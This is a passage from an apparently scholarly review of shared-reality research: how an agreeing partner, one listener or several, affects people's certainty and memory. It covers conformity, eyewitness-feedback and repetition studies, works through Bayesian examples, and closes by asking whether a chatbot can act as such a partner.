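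The online chats between strangers that Higgins and colleagues mention in their review come from this paper. The researchers paired up 232 people and gave each pair twelve minutes to work out what was going on in two ambiguous pictures. Observers who did not know the hypotheses then read the transcripts and rated how often the pair:

- remarked that they had been thinking the same thing;
- voiced agreement or a common feeling;
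- said much the same thing at nearly the same moment;
- finished or built on each other's ideas.

In one chat, a partner wondered whether an empty chair in the picture meant a seance, and the other responded by scolding an imaginary Carol for forgetting the ouija board. Pairs who showed more signs like this reported higher SR-G, with a standardised coefficient of 0.44 (one standard deviation more of these signs was associated with 0.44 of a standard deviation more SR-G). The feeling therefore has some basis in what people say to each other. Observers can identify these signs without questioning the participants, but they cannot tell from them whether a particular person felt a meeting of minds.

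Higgins and colleagues describe a link with certainty, which had a coefficient of 0.43 for SR-G. The coefficient was still between 0.30 and 0.36 after each of the researchers' controls, which were for closeness, agreement about the pictures, similarity and feeling listened to. For these analyses, the researchers left out the SR-G item about whether the pair "became more certain" of how they perceived things, which would produce a link with certainty almost by itself.

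*Merged Minds* also proposes a path from the conversational signs, through SR-G, to certainty. The signs were associated with higher SR-G (0.34), and SR-G was associated with greater certainty (0.61), which makes an indirect path of about 0.20. However, the total relation between the signs and certainty was only 0.10 and could have been due to chance, so the pairs who looked most in tune were not reliably more certain than the others. The study did not establish that the signs lead to certainty.

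Certainty may have come first, or cheerful people may have given high ratings to everything. The study also measured certainty only after the chat, and nobody in it examined the pictures alone. The results therefore show which people were more certain than others, but not whether talking made anyone more certain.

Another experiment in *Merged Minds* suggests that a wish for shared reality can also produce these signs. Couples tasted foods, felt fabrics and looked at colours, then received a score, supposedly from a computer program, for how far their sensory experiences overlapped. The score was randomly set at 32% or 82%, and couples were told that the average was 57%. Among couples who usually felt they saw the world alike, those given the low score then voiced more agreement, finished more of each other's ideas and made more references that only the two of them would understand. Couples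 who usually felt this less showed no such reaction. If people voice more agreement when they fear that they differ, a transcript full of agreement may reflect an effort to restore the feeling of shared reality.

The 2024 paper covers the same 232 strangers, who had also filled in SR-T about the pictures. SR-G predicted certainty about the pictures better than SR-T did, even though SR-T measures agreement about the pictures themselves and SR-G measures only a general sense of seeing the world alike. SR-T predicted certainty by itself (0.34), but its coefficient fell to 0.01 when SR-G was added to the analysis, while SR-G's was 0.42. SR-T was still closely tied to trust in the partner's judgement (0.62) after the same adjustment.

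Rossignac-Milon and colleagues (2024) suggest that agreeing about the pictures may have made people more certain only to the extent that it made them feel they saw the world alike. That is possible, but this analysis appears to have used all eight SR-G items, including the one about becoming more certain, which gives SR-G an unfair advantage. The two questionnaires also overlap a good deal, so small differences between them can determine which one appears to explain the increase in certainty.

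### Pairing strangers by their answers

To learn whether agreement causes the general feeling, researchers have to assign agreement at random in a real conversation. Mahaphanit, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *When and why does shared reality generalize?*, did this with 320 pairs of strangers. Everyone first answered 35 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and daily habits. A computer then gave each pair one question to discuss by text for three minutes. Some pairs got a question they had answered alike, some got one they had answered in opposite ways, and some got one chosen at random.

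SR-G averaged 4.61 on the seven-point scale after pairs discussed an opinion they shared, 4.25 after a random question and 4.05 after a disagreement. Agreement therefore raised the sense of seeing the world alike by only about a third of a point compared with a random topic. The gap between agreeing and disagreeing pairs was 0.56 points, whereas the invented partners in the picture study produced a gap of about three points in SR-T. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that agreement on a single opinion would affect a judgement about the world in general less than agreement on twenty ratings affects a judgement about those ratings.

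Even the disagreeing pairs scored around the middle of the scale. They had three minutes of free conversation in which to find something else in common, and Mahaphanit and colleagues think that some of them tried to. When participants guessed which of the 35 opinions their partner shared, those in disagreeing pairs expected to share 58%, and those in agreeing pairs 65%. The more opinions people expected to share, the higher their SR-G scores, and this relation was strongest among disagreeing pairs.

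People expected more agreement on related questions. After agreeing about God, for instance, they became more confident of agreeing on other religious questions than on whether television is better than films. *How does shared reality generalize?* (2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, compared three mathematical models of these guesses. One assumed random answers, and another assumed that people know how common each opinion is. The best-fitting model also assumed that people know which opinions tend to go together, and that they revise their guesses by the rules of probability after finding one match. On this account, the feeling of shared reality is partly an inference from a small sample of opinions.

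A later study, *Generalized shared reality arises in brief interactions from structured social inferences*, added participants who learned their partner's opinion without talking to them. When that opinion matched their own, they too expected more agreement on related topics, but talking made people more likely to assume that they had things in common.

The pairing experiment shows that agreement raises SR-G. This is stronger causal evidence than the chats about pictures provide, but it concerns a different effect. The experiment did not measure how sure people were of the opinions they discussed, so the evidence that SR-G increases certainty is still correlational.

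### A lenient and a strict standard

Whether an experiment has found a shared reality depends on how strict the standard is, and two standards will be useful for judging chatbots.

The lenient standard is *reported commonality*. A partner meets it if people report seeing the target the same way as the partner, and report this more than people in a suitable comparison group do. SR-T is the natural measure to use. SR-G can add support, but it concerns the partner's outlook as a whole, so it could be high even when the person and the partner disagree about the target.

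The strict standard requires people to report having a view in common with their partner and to show a lasting change in memory or trusted belief. After the conversation, they must remember the target in a way that fits the common view, or rely on that view as a belief without the partner there to repeat it. The report is still necessary because people's memories or beliefs can also change when they merely pick up information.

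Nadia would meet the lenient standard if she said that she and the chatbot saw Tom's silence the same way. She would meet the strict one if she also either remembered him a week later as glaring at her when he had only looked at the table, or treated his hostility as settled and stopped inviting him to her planning meetings. Since she suspected Tom before she opened the chat, a researcher would need to know what she remembered and how sure she was beforehand. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake an old suspicion for a new change.

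The picture study and the pairing experiment are relevant only to the lenient standard. The memory experiments that included SR-T come closer to the strict one, but they give little support for calling the effect "lasting". Schmalbach and colleagues waited only about five minutes before testing memory, and in the experiment by Pinelli and colleagues the recall bias had disappeared within a week.

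## One listener or three

In most of the experiments so far, participants had one listener, much as Nadia has one partner in a chat window. Festinger, however, wrote about anchoring an opinion in a *group*. Researchers have tested whether one partner can do what a group does by varying the number of listeners in the saying-is-believing procedure.

Older findings had seemed to conflict on whether expecting to address an audience is enough to bias memory. Zimmerman and Bauer in 1956, and Schramm and Danielson in 1958, found that people who merely expected to address an audience remembered the material in a way that suited that audience. Higgins and Rholes in 1978 found no recall bias unless participants wrote their description. Echterhoff and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that the audiences in the 1950s studies were interest groups with a known position, whereas the listener in the 1978 study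 was a single stranger.

In a 2007 experiment by Higgins, Echterhoff, Crespillo and Kopietz, participants learned the attitude of either one listener or three who all agreed. Some then wrote a description of the target, and the researchers stopped the others from writing one. With one listener, recall shifted only if participants had written a description. With three, it shifted even if they hadn't, and participants trusted the three listeners' judgement more than the single listener's.

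Describing Michael to a stranger therefore seems to partly help a person reach a common view, a step that is apparently unnecessary when they face three people who already agree. But three opinions of Michael are also better information about him than one. The SR-T questionnaire did not exist yet, so trust and recall served as proxies for the feeling of sharing a view, and participants might have picked up the group's opinion without that feeling.

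### When three listeners had less effect than one

A year later, Hausmann, Levine and Higgins's *Communication and Group Perception* (2008) reported what looks almost like the opposite result. It extended the procedure to descriptions of a small group of people. In the first study, one listener biased participants' recall but three did not. In the second, three listeners did have an effect once they confirmed the description by correctly identifying its subject.

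| Experiment | Listeners | What happened | Recall bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and others, 2007 | One | Participant wrote a description | Yes |
| | One | Participant wrote nothing | No |
| | Three | Participant wrote nothing | Yes |
| *Communication and Group Perception*, first study | One | Participant wrote a description | Yes |
| | Three | Participant wrote a description | No |
| *Communication and Group Perception*, second study | Three | Participant wrote a description and the listeners confirmed it | Yes |

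Echterhoff and colleagues attribute the 2008 results to participants' uncertainty about whether they had got through to the listeners. This uncertainty could be greater with three listeners. Suppose a participant thinks each listener has an 80% chance of recognising the people she describes. If three listeners work separately, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Confirmation that they succeeded removes the doubt. Their explanation may also reconcile the two experiments, because the people who wrote nothing in 2007 had no message that could fail.

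Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, suggest another explanation. The three listeners in Hausmann's first study worked alone, so participants may have seen them as separate individuals with separate views. In the second study, the listeners discussed the target and made a joint decision, which may have made them look more like a single unit, a quality psychologists call *entitativity*. The successful group differed from the unsuccessful one in both confirmation and joint discussion, so comparing the two studies cannot show which of them mattered.

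Liang and colleagues tested their idea on 57 students at a Japanese university, who described a laptop to an audience of six:

1. The student saw a photograph of the six and a sheet showing that they liked or disliked the laptop.
2. A memo of the audience's discussion portrayed them either as similar people with common goals, talking actively, or as people with different origins, hobbies and goals.
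3. The student read ambiguous customer reviews of the laptop, then wrote an email that would supposedly help the six pick it out from four laptops.
4. After ten minutes of number puzzles, the student tried to recall the reviews, gave an impression of the laptop, and rated how far one could trust the audience's judgement of it.

The audience's attitude had no overall effect on what students wrote or thought. But students who both saw the six as a unit and trusted them slanted their emails towards the audience's view, and their own impressions of the laptop moved the same way. The combination of attitude, unity and trust explained an additional 21% of the variation in the emails and 13% of the variation in impressions, but none of the variation in recall.

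This evidence is thin. Liang and colleagues left six students out of the analysis, and a result that depends on three factors at once is unstable in a sample of about fifty. The memo also had a modest effect. Even the "united" audience scored only 3.10 for unity on a five-point scale, while the other scored 2.38. The researchers did not assign trust at random. Students rated their trust in the audience at the end, so those who had come to agree with it may have trusted it more as a result. The study also had no single listener for comparison.

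Still, the result suggests that extra listeners may contribute little unless they seem to hold one view. If students had been weighing evidence, they might have been more impressed by six dissimilar people who agreed than by six similar people who had persuaded one another.

Listeners can also disagree openly. In a 1991 experiment that Pinelli and colleagues summarize, McCann and others had participants describe someone to two audiences with different attitudes, fifteen minutes apart. A week later, the participants' own attitudes leaned towards those of the audience they had addressed last. A 2020 study by Mata and Semin found no such effect of order on memory, and neither did Pinelli and colleagues.

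### Can trust replace numbers?

Echterhoff and his co-authors think that agreement from more listeners has a greater effect because it raises the communicator's epistemic trust in them. In *Creating shared reality in interpersonal and intergroup communication*, Echterhoff and Higgins treat the listener's judgement and the communicator's own message as separate influences on what the communicator ends up believing. Each counts for more the more confident the communicator is that it is valid. On this account, three agreeing listeners matter because their judgement seems more likely to be right, and anything else that made it seem so should have a similar effect.

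The best test of this is the 2017 work by Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins on German students and Turkish listeners. The recall bias was absent with one ordinary Turkish listener, but it returned with one who knew the target more closely or with three who agreed.

The researchers also prevented some participants from producing a message by telling them that the recording device was unavailable. Echterhoff and colleagues then analysed all the experiments together and found that recall bias tended to grow as more of three conditions were met: the participant had produced a message, the listener had relevant knowledge, and several listeners agreed. This trend is weaker evidence than the separate experiments because it compares participants across experiments.

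In their 2021 review, Higgins and colleagues report that the bias was as large with three knowledgeable out-group listeners as with one in-group listener whose opinion no one else backed up. So participants needed three outsiders to be influenced as much as they were by one member of their own group.

That supports the idea that trust in one listener can substitute for having several, but participants had described the target to the in-group listener. In their 2009 paper, Echterhoff and colleagues go further and suggest that one close friend, parent or spouse might shift a person's memory even if the person says nothing, as the group of three did in 2007. They also suggest that a group someone distrusts on a given subject might not have this effect until the person tailors a message to it. For example, a teenager may not initially share her family's opinion of a friend, but may come to share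 it after tailoring what she tells them about the friend. They present both ideas as possibilities for future studies to test.

Later work on close relationships mostly addresses other questions. The experiment with couples by Rossignac-Milon and colleagues, for instance, did not compare the partner with a group or test whether a partner's opinion changes memory without conversation. The prediction about friends and spouses therefore rests mainly on experiments that varied how appealing a single listener was to participants, including the Cologne experiments on trust. In a 2009 study of eyewitnesses by Kopietz, Echterhoff and others, students retold an incident to another student who had an opinion of the suspects. Their memories and judgements moved further towards that opinion if the listener had a similar academic background to theirs. Pierucci, Klein and Carnaghi (2011) had participants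 describe a person to someone they had earlier rated as a desirable or an undesirable conversation partner. Only those with a desirable partner adapted their descriptions to the partner's attitude.

All of these point in the predicted direction, but none shows how large the gap is between a close friend and three strangers. The experiment with the company board member also suggests that expertise alone may not earn this kind of trust.

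### One stranger who agrees

Unlike Nadia's chatbot, none of these listeners confirmed an opinion that participants already held. *If you agree with me, it must be true* (Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff, 2026) reports four experiments on that kind of confirmation, with 1,342 people.

The experiments used a version of the hiring task from the SR-T experiments. An invented partner called Mike agreed or disagreed with four of a participant's five choices. In the first experiment, SR-T averaged 5.70 when Mike mostly agreed and 2.59 when he mostly disagreed, an effect size of 3.92. The effect size in the second experiment was 3.99, so the effect is at least as large as in the picture study.

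The researchers also tested whether Mike's verdict affected what participants thought of the applicants. Each applicant's photograph appeared with one favourable and one unfavourable trait, and participants quickly chose the trait that fitted better. In the first experiment, participants whose Mike agreed with them picked the favourable trait 84% of the time for applicants they had chosen and 76% for applicants they had rejected. When Mike disagreed, both figures were 78%. The effect size was 0.44, about a ninth of the effect on SR-T, and fell to 0.28 in the second experiment and 0.25 in the third.

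Agreement seems to have strengthened participants' general verdict on each applicant more than any detailed impression of him. In the third experiment, it affected judgments of job-relevant traits, such as competence, but not of irrelevant ones, such as being sentimental. In the fourth, it did not make participants more likely to attribute to an applicant the traits his profile stated or implied.

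However, these experiments had no neutral partner. Participants whom Mike contradicted in the first experiment no longer favoured the people they had chosen, so his disagreement may have removed a preference they would otherwise have kept. If so, the 0.44 partly measures the effect of being contradicted. People who reported a stronger sense of sharing Mike's view were only slightly more consistent in their judgements, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.23. The feeling is evidently much easier to produce than the change in belief, and a high SR-T score is a weak indicator of how far a particular person's judgement has moved.

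Mike always worked alone, so we don't know what two more partners would have added. Masi and colleagues distinguish personal confirmation by a peer from impersonal consensus, such as being told that 85% of people agree. A larger number might make a choice look better supported without making anyone feel more in tune with Mike.

One partner, even a stranger, is therefore enough to meet the lenient standard. One partner can also bias people's memory for at least several minutes, if those people have put the matter into words and have some trust in the partner. A group has an advantage over one partner when people only listen, or when they would doubt any single member. It can lose that advantage if its members seem like separate individuals who may each have understood something different.

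Nadia typed out her account of the meeting, and the chatbot explicitly confirmed it. A single human listener has the most influence in these circumstances, so the lack of other listeners is no reason to expect a weak effect. A better reason would be that she does not trust a chatbot's judgement of Tom, or does not believe that it has one.

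## How much confidence one agreeing voice adds

The memory experiments show that a single listener can influence what people remember, but few of them measured how confident people were. To tell whether an agreeing partner makes people too confident, we also need to know how much confidence the agreement justifies.

### What agreement ought to be worth

Suppose Nadia is 60% sure that Tom's silence in a meeting was hostile. A colleague who was there, and who has not heard her opinion, then says that Tom seemed hostile. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how likely the colleague was to say so if Tom was hostile, and how likely if Tom was not.

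Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. At 60%, the odds that Nadia is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong)

If the colleague reads people correctly 80% of the time, he will agree with Nadia 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. His agreement therefore multiplies her odds of being right by 80/20, or 4. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. The table applies the same rule to other partners.

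| Who agrees with Nadia | Chance of this if she is right | Chance of this if she is wrong | Her certainty should go from 60% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent judge who is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Three such judges | 51% | 0.8% | 99% |
| A partner who likes to agree | 95% | 80% | 64% |
| A partner who always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Agreement from the partner who likes to agree adds only four points of confidence, because he would probably have agreed anyway. About eight such partners, each judging independently, would have to agree to add as much confidence as one good judge. A partner who always agrees adds none, even if he agrees warmly.

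Almost all of what one can learn from an agreeable partner comes from his rare objections. If he tells Nadia she is wrong, her certainty should drop to 27%, the same as if the good judge had said so. He objects to 5% of her correct readings and 20% of her mistaken ones, while the good judge objects to 20% and 80%, so an objection from either is four times as likely when she is wrong.

We can also use the rule to check whether a particular rise in certainty was reasonable. When Nadia went from 60% to 75% after her conversation, her odds doubled from 1.5 to 3. That was reasonable only if her partner was twice as likely to agree with her when Tom was hostile as when he was not.

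The 99% figure for three judges holds only if their judgements are *independent*, meaning that once we know whether Tom was hostile, one colleague's verdict gives no further clue to another's. If two of the three took the third's word, their agreement counts as one opinion, and Nadia should be only 86% confident. Judgements may not be independent even if the colleagues have never spoken to each other. If Tom scowls whenever he forgets his glasses, everyone at the table may mistake the scowl for hostility.

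Such shared mistakes also affect how confident people are. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) put people who never met into imaginary pairs and used the more confident member's answer to each question. This reproduced the usual advantage of pairs over individuals. But confidence tracked how many people gave an answer rather than whether it was correct, so the method should mislead on questions that most people get wrong.

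### An ally against a majority

The most famous evidence that one agreeing person matters comes from Solomon Asch, but much of it measures how often people go along with a group, not how certain they feel. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, describes experiments in which seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer. People make mistakes on fewer than 1% of such comparisons when alone, but the 123 subjects went along with the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants had money at stake.

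Asch then gave the subject a partner who answered truthfully, and errors dropped to a quarter of their previous level. FORRT's *Conformity*, an overview of how the classic findings have held up, reports a larger drop, from 32% to 5%.

Asch's next experiments cast doubt on whether the partner's agreement made subjects surer of what they saw. In one, the partner disagreed with both the subject and the majority, and picked a line even further from correct than the majority's choice. Errors still fell to 9%, about the same as with a truthful partner. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1971 experiment by Allen and Levine in which the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained of not seeing the lines very well. He also reduced conformity. By the arithmetic above, someone who can hardly see the lines provides almost no evidence about them, and someone who picks the worst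 line provides evidence against the subject's answer. Like the truthful partner, both dissenters ended the group's unanimity, so the subject was no longer the only one to disagree with the majority.

In another version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Of 27 subjects, 18 never gave in while they had his support. Once he switched, they gave in about as often as people who had never had a partner. If he had convinced them that they could trust their eyesight, one might expect some of that confidence to last, although his switch also gave them a reason to doubt it. When he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less, so some of his influence lasted.

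Asch's subjects felt warm and close towards the partner and credited him with "inspiring confidence", but they denied that he was the reason for their independence. They may have been wrong about this, since those who gave in also underestimated how often they had done so. Asch counted answers but did not measure how sure people were of them, so subjects could have felt surer with a partner, or felt just as unsure and found it easier to say what they saw.

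Asch also varied the number of opponents. A single opponent had little effect, with an error rate of 3.6%. The rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but adding more made little difference, and it was 31.2% with fifteen. The experiment directly compares one voice with several, but those voices contradicted the subject about something plainly visible. It therefore doesn't show that one *agreeing* voice adds little certainty about something unclear.

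In the story, Nadia has no majority against her. The ally effect would matter if everyone else at the meeting had told her that Tom was perfectly friendly, because one person on her side might then make her much more likely to stick to her view in public.

### Agreement without opposition

Baron and colleagues (1996), in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity*, studied how simply learning that others agree affects people's opinions. In the first study, college women's ratings of people's attractiveness became more extreme when others agreed with them and less extreme when others disagreed. In the second, dental patients' ratings of the comfort of the dentist's chair became more extreme when fellow patients or the dentist agreed. In the third, participants whose opinion was corroborated were more confident in it and gave more money to charity.

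In the fourth study, the researchers varied how long participants saw the people they were rating. Agreement and contradiction changed confidence more after a brief look, which would make sense if people rely more on others' opinions when they have little evidence of their own. The effect on the ratings themselves was the same after a brief look as after a long one. A statistical analysis supported the idea that agreement raises confidence, which in turn makes ratings more extreme. But if confidence alone explained the extremity, a brief look should have increased the effect on both, so confidence is probably only part of the explanation.

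Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, come closer to measuring what one partner adds. They worked with 16 pairs of men who knew each other:

1. Each man watched two brief displays of striped patches and chose the display that contained a patch with stronger contrast than the rest.
2. He privately bet between 20p and £1 on his choice.
3. The screens then showed both men's choices and bets.
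4. The two talked and placed a joint bet on a joint answer.

The researchers kept adjusting the difficulty so that each man was right about 70% of the time. Two independent judges with that accuracy agree on the right answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of trials and on the wrong one in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. An answer they agree on is therefore right 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. So agreement should raise confidence by 14 points, from 70% to 84%, and disagreement should lower it by 20 points, to 50%.

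The bets showed the opposite pattern, with joint bets 1.29 standard deviations higher than private ones after agreement but only 0.38 lower after disagreement. Accuracy also rose more with agreement than it fell with disagreement, and by talking, the pairs resolved their disagreements much better than a coin toss would have. Agreement between two people who each look for themselves is good evidence, and these men seem to have given it roughly the right weight rather than becoming overconfident.

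On 50 of the 256 trials, however, neither display contained a stronger patch. The men could not tell these trials from the others, and they agreed about half the time by chance. Talking to a partner changed their bets by as much on these trials as on ordinary ones. Agreement can therefore make people surer even when there is no right answer. A joint bet is not quite a private feeling of certainty, though, because a partner also shares the blame if the bet fails.

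### Witnesses who were all wrong

In everyday life, it is rarely clear whether a person who gained confidence was right. Elizabeth Luus and Gary Wells ran an experiment in which nearly everyone was wrong. Luus's dissertation, *Eyewitness confidence*, describes how they staged a theft 70 times, each time in front of two unsuspecting people, and separated the witnesses before campus security arrived. Each witness then looked for the thief in a set of photographs that did not include him. The researchers worded the instructions to encourage a choice, and 96% of the 140 witnesses picked an innocent person.

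The researchers then told some witnesses that their co-witness had supposedly picked the same photograph, and others that the co-witness had picked a different one or rejected them all. A control group heard nothing. Someone posing as a security officer then asked the witnesses how sure they were. Compared with the control group, those who heard that their co-witness agreed were markedly more certain, and those who heard of disagreement were much less certain. Luus and Wells (1994) reported the same pattern in *The Malleability of Eyewitness Confidence*.

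This is the cleanest test of one agreeing voice because people had already formed a view, a single person confirmed it, no majority opposed them, and comparison with a neutral group shows that agreement itself raised certainty. By Bayes' rule, some increase was reasonable, because two witnesses who separately pick the same face from a set are usually more likely to be right. The researchers later told some witnesses that this information was a mistake, and that the co-witness had chosen someone else or nobody knew whom he or she had chosen. Certainty should have returned to its starting level once the evidence was withdrawn, but with one exception, these corrections did not undo the change in confidence.

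With nine conditions, each group had only about 15 witnesses, so the study shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. *Eyewitness confidence* also reports that 378 people watched videotapes of the testimony, and that their ratings of the witnesses' credibility rose or fell largely in line with what those witnesses had heard. One invented agreement could therefore increase the confidence of people who had not seen the event themselves.

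Seelau's dissertation, *Ecphoric similarity and confidence judgments of eyewitnesses* (1995), reports that outside information increased both witnesses' confidence and how closely they thought the chosen face resembled their memory of the culprit. The second effect changes how the target seems to the person, so it is more like the recall bias than a simple adjustment of the odds is.

The person running a lineup can have the same effect as a co-witness. In 1998 Wells and Amy Bradfield had people pick someone from a lineup that did not contain the culprit, then told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect." Those witnesses reported more confidence, and they also remembered being more confident when they chose and having a better view of the crime. Hearing that the police suspect the same man can reasonably make a witness surer afterward, but it cannot change how well she had seen the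 crime or how sure she was before she heard it.

A 2014 meta-analysis of many such experiments, by Steblay, Wells and Douglass, confirmed that approving feedback inflates witnesses' reports. According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded some of Wells's work, the feedback distorted memories even when it was delayed by 48 hours. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports on 134 witnesses to actual crimes at an identification suite in the United Kingdom. Before any feedback, the witnesses' answers to several questions helped distinguish those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a stand-in. Feedback is harmful partly because it makes such answers less informative.

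Court records show how far a witness's confidence can rise, though many things besides agreement affect it. BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a 2011 study of people later cleared by DNA evidence. In 161 cases, a witness had confidently identified the wrong person in court. For 92 of these, there was information about the witness's confidence at the first identification, and none of those witnesses had been confident then. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness confidence can predict accuracy of identifications, researchers find* reports that Wixted and Wells therefore recommend relying only on what witnesses say at the first identification, before repeated identifications, coaching or approval can raise their confidence.

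Agreement on one answer does not necessarily make people trust their memory in general. In *The effects of co-witness discussion on confidence and precision in eyewitness memory*, Rechdan, Hope and colleagues (2018) showed 92 people a video of a crime. An actor then confidently agreed with their answers to some questions, disagreed with them, or gave no feedback. The participants later answered different questions alone. Those the actor had disagreed with gave fewer precise details than the others, and the researchers reported no gain from agreement.

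### Confidence from explaining oneself

Some of the confidence people gain from an agreeable conversation does not come from agreement. *By George, I Think You've Got It* (Garrioch, 1997) summarizes a 1981 experiment by Wells and others in which witnesses to a staged theft expected a cross-examination. Half of them rehearsed their answers after a briefing from a "prosecutor", and the rest waited 25 minutes. Those who rehearsed became more confident in their identification, and the increase was largest among those who had picked the wrong person. The "prosecutor" asked them to prepare their answers but did not confirm that the answers were right.

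In three studies, Heath and Gonzalez (1995), *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, found that discussing decisions with others made people more confident but did not make their decisions better. Of the explanations they tested, "rationale construction" fitted best, meaning that people grow surer of a choice because they have to explain or justify it. If people had gained confidence by collecting information from each other, their decisions should have improved.

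Nadia also had to set out her case when she described the meeting, so only a comparison with a neutral partner could separate any effect of the agreement from any effect of explaining. Luus and Wells avoided this problem because their witnesses never talked to each other and only heard a report of the other's choice.

Having one partner on their side may make people less willing to listen to anyone else, an effect that researchers would miss if they asked only how certain people felt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes research by Julia Minson in which pairs made estimates together and could then revise them after seeing other people's. The pairs were overconfident and made too little use of this outside input. Their estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to it.

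### One voice that sounds like several

By Bayes' rule, hearing a partner repeat the same opinion should not increase confidence in it unless the partner has learned something new in the meantime. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) tested whether people discount such repetition.

In their first study, 177 students read comments from an imaginary focus group about preserving open space in New Jersey. Some read one favourable comment from a man called Jim. Others read three, either all from Jim or one each from Jim, Mark and John. The students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners supported the policy. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three from Jim and 72% after three from different people.

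Weaver and colleagues conclude that, across their studies, one person speaking three times had on average 90% of the influence of three people. That figure compares total estimates, and a single comment would have produced most of each estimate. The gains over a single comment are more revealing, since Jim's repetition added 9 points where three people added 15, or about 60% as much. In a second study, in which 60 students judged what employees of the music company Napster wanted, repetition had almost the full effect of three separate people. Repetition should have no effect if the speaker has nothing new to say, but in both studies its effect was far above zero.

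Students may have assumed that Jim would keep talking only if others in the group agreed with him. To rule this out, the researchers had 305 people read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party. Some saw the email three times, in what looked like a software fault. This group estimated that 44% of the party agreed with the email, compared with 38% among those who saw it once. The result was the same among the 271 people who correctly answered that the messages were identical copies from one writer. Weaver and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. People usually hear common opinions more often, so an opinion that comes to mind easily feels widely held.

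Knowing the group protects people from this mistake, but perhaps not for long. Princeton students knew that most of their fellow students opposed setting up professional schools, and a student who argued for them three times did not at first change their estimate of campus opinion. But after five minutes of reading an unrelated article, students who had seen the repeated argument rated support higher than those who had seen it once (4.37 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale). Weaver and colleagues suggest that the argument still felt familiar after the students had forgotten where the familiarity came from.

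These studies directly compare one voice with three, with nobody opposed, but they measure how popular an opinion seems, not how sure people are of their own. It is plausible that people become surer of an opinion when it seems popular, since they often take popularity as a sign of truth, but this doesn't always happen. Weaver and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which a student who gave three arguments for compulsory exams persuaded people no more than one who gave a single argument. They suspect that participants already knew how unpopular such exams were.

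People just as easily overlook how much other people's opinions depend on each other. In 2019 Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports all drew on one original source as when each report had its own source. They were equally confident even just after saying that separate sources were more believable. Some of Asch's subjects gave in to the majority even though they suspected its members were "sheep" copying the first person to answer, which would have made the seven opinions worth only one.

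The investigation of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing shows how such a consensus can form. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the attack. Two at first thought he had come alone. The third believed he had an accomplice, and the other two came to believe this after talking to their colleague. The FBI now thinks the "accomplice" was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day. An investigator who treated the three matching accounts as independent would have been almost certain that McVeigh had an accomplice, even though all three accounts came from one person's mistake.

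We still have to infer how much more three separate partners add to a person's own certainty than one does. Luus and Wells used only one co-witness, and Pescetelli and colleagues used only pairs. The dental study included both fellow patients and a single dentist, but they differed in expertise as well as in number. Three independent judges should in principle be worth far more than one, but people respond strongly to a single voice and count repeated or borrowed opinions as if they were new. The real advantage of a group is therefore probably smaller than the step from 86% to 99% suggests.

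## Can an AI system be a partner in a shared reality?

One human partner can make people surer of an opinion and change what they remember. For a chatbot to do this in the same way, its user would have to experience its reply as another view of the matter. No published study appears to have tested that directly, by asking people to complete the SR-T or SR-G about an AI partner or by making an AI the listener in a saying-is-believing experiment. The nearest studies measure closeness, liking and a sense of being understood, and people can feel all of these without sharing a view.

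The four conditions for a shared reality concern Nadia's own experience, so she could meet them all with a chatbot whether or not language models have beliefs. But meeting them is difficult because she knows she is writing to a machine.

### Does the chatbot seem to have a view?

A shared reality requires a common inner state, so Nadia must think the chatbot has some view of Tom. People credit AI with thought more readily than with feeling. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), respondents gave AIs an average rating of 67 out of 100 for thinking analytically, but 37 for experiencing emotions. Both figures had been a few points lower in 2021. On the same scale, language models averaged 43 for having their own motivations and 41 for self-awareness.

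Going by these averages, Nadia might accept that the chatbot judged Tom hostile but not that it resented him on her behalf. She would then share a judgement with it, though not a feeling. But people who credit a machine with analysis may credit it with a view only in a weak sense. A driver may say her navigation app "thinks" the motorway is faster without feeling that she and the app see the road the same way.

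People may also tell a survey something different from what they feel in conversation. Many of the users in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) knew that the AI was artificial but still described its care and understanding as genuine. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes people who formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities.

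Most people do not think chatbots are conscious, but many address them as "you" and experience them as having a lasting personality. In the philosophical paper *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) calls such a chatbot a "quasi-Other" and argues that people can get a sense of social confirmation from it without believing it is a person.

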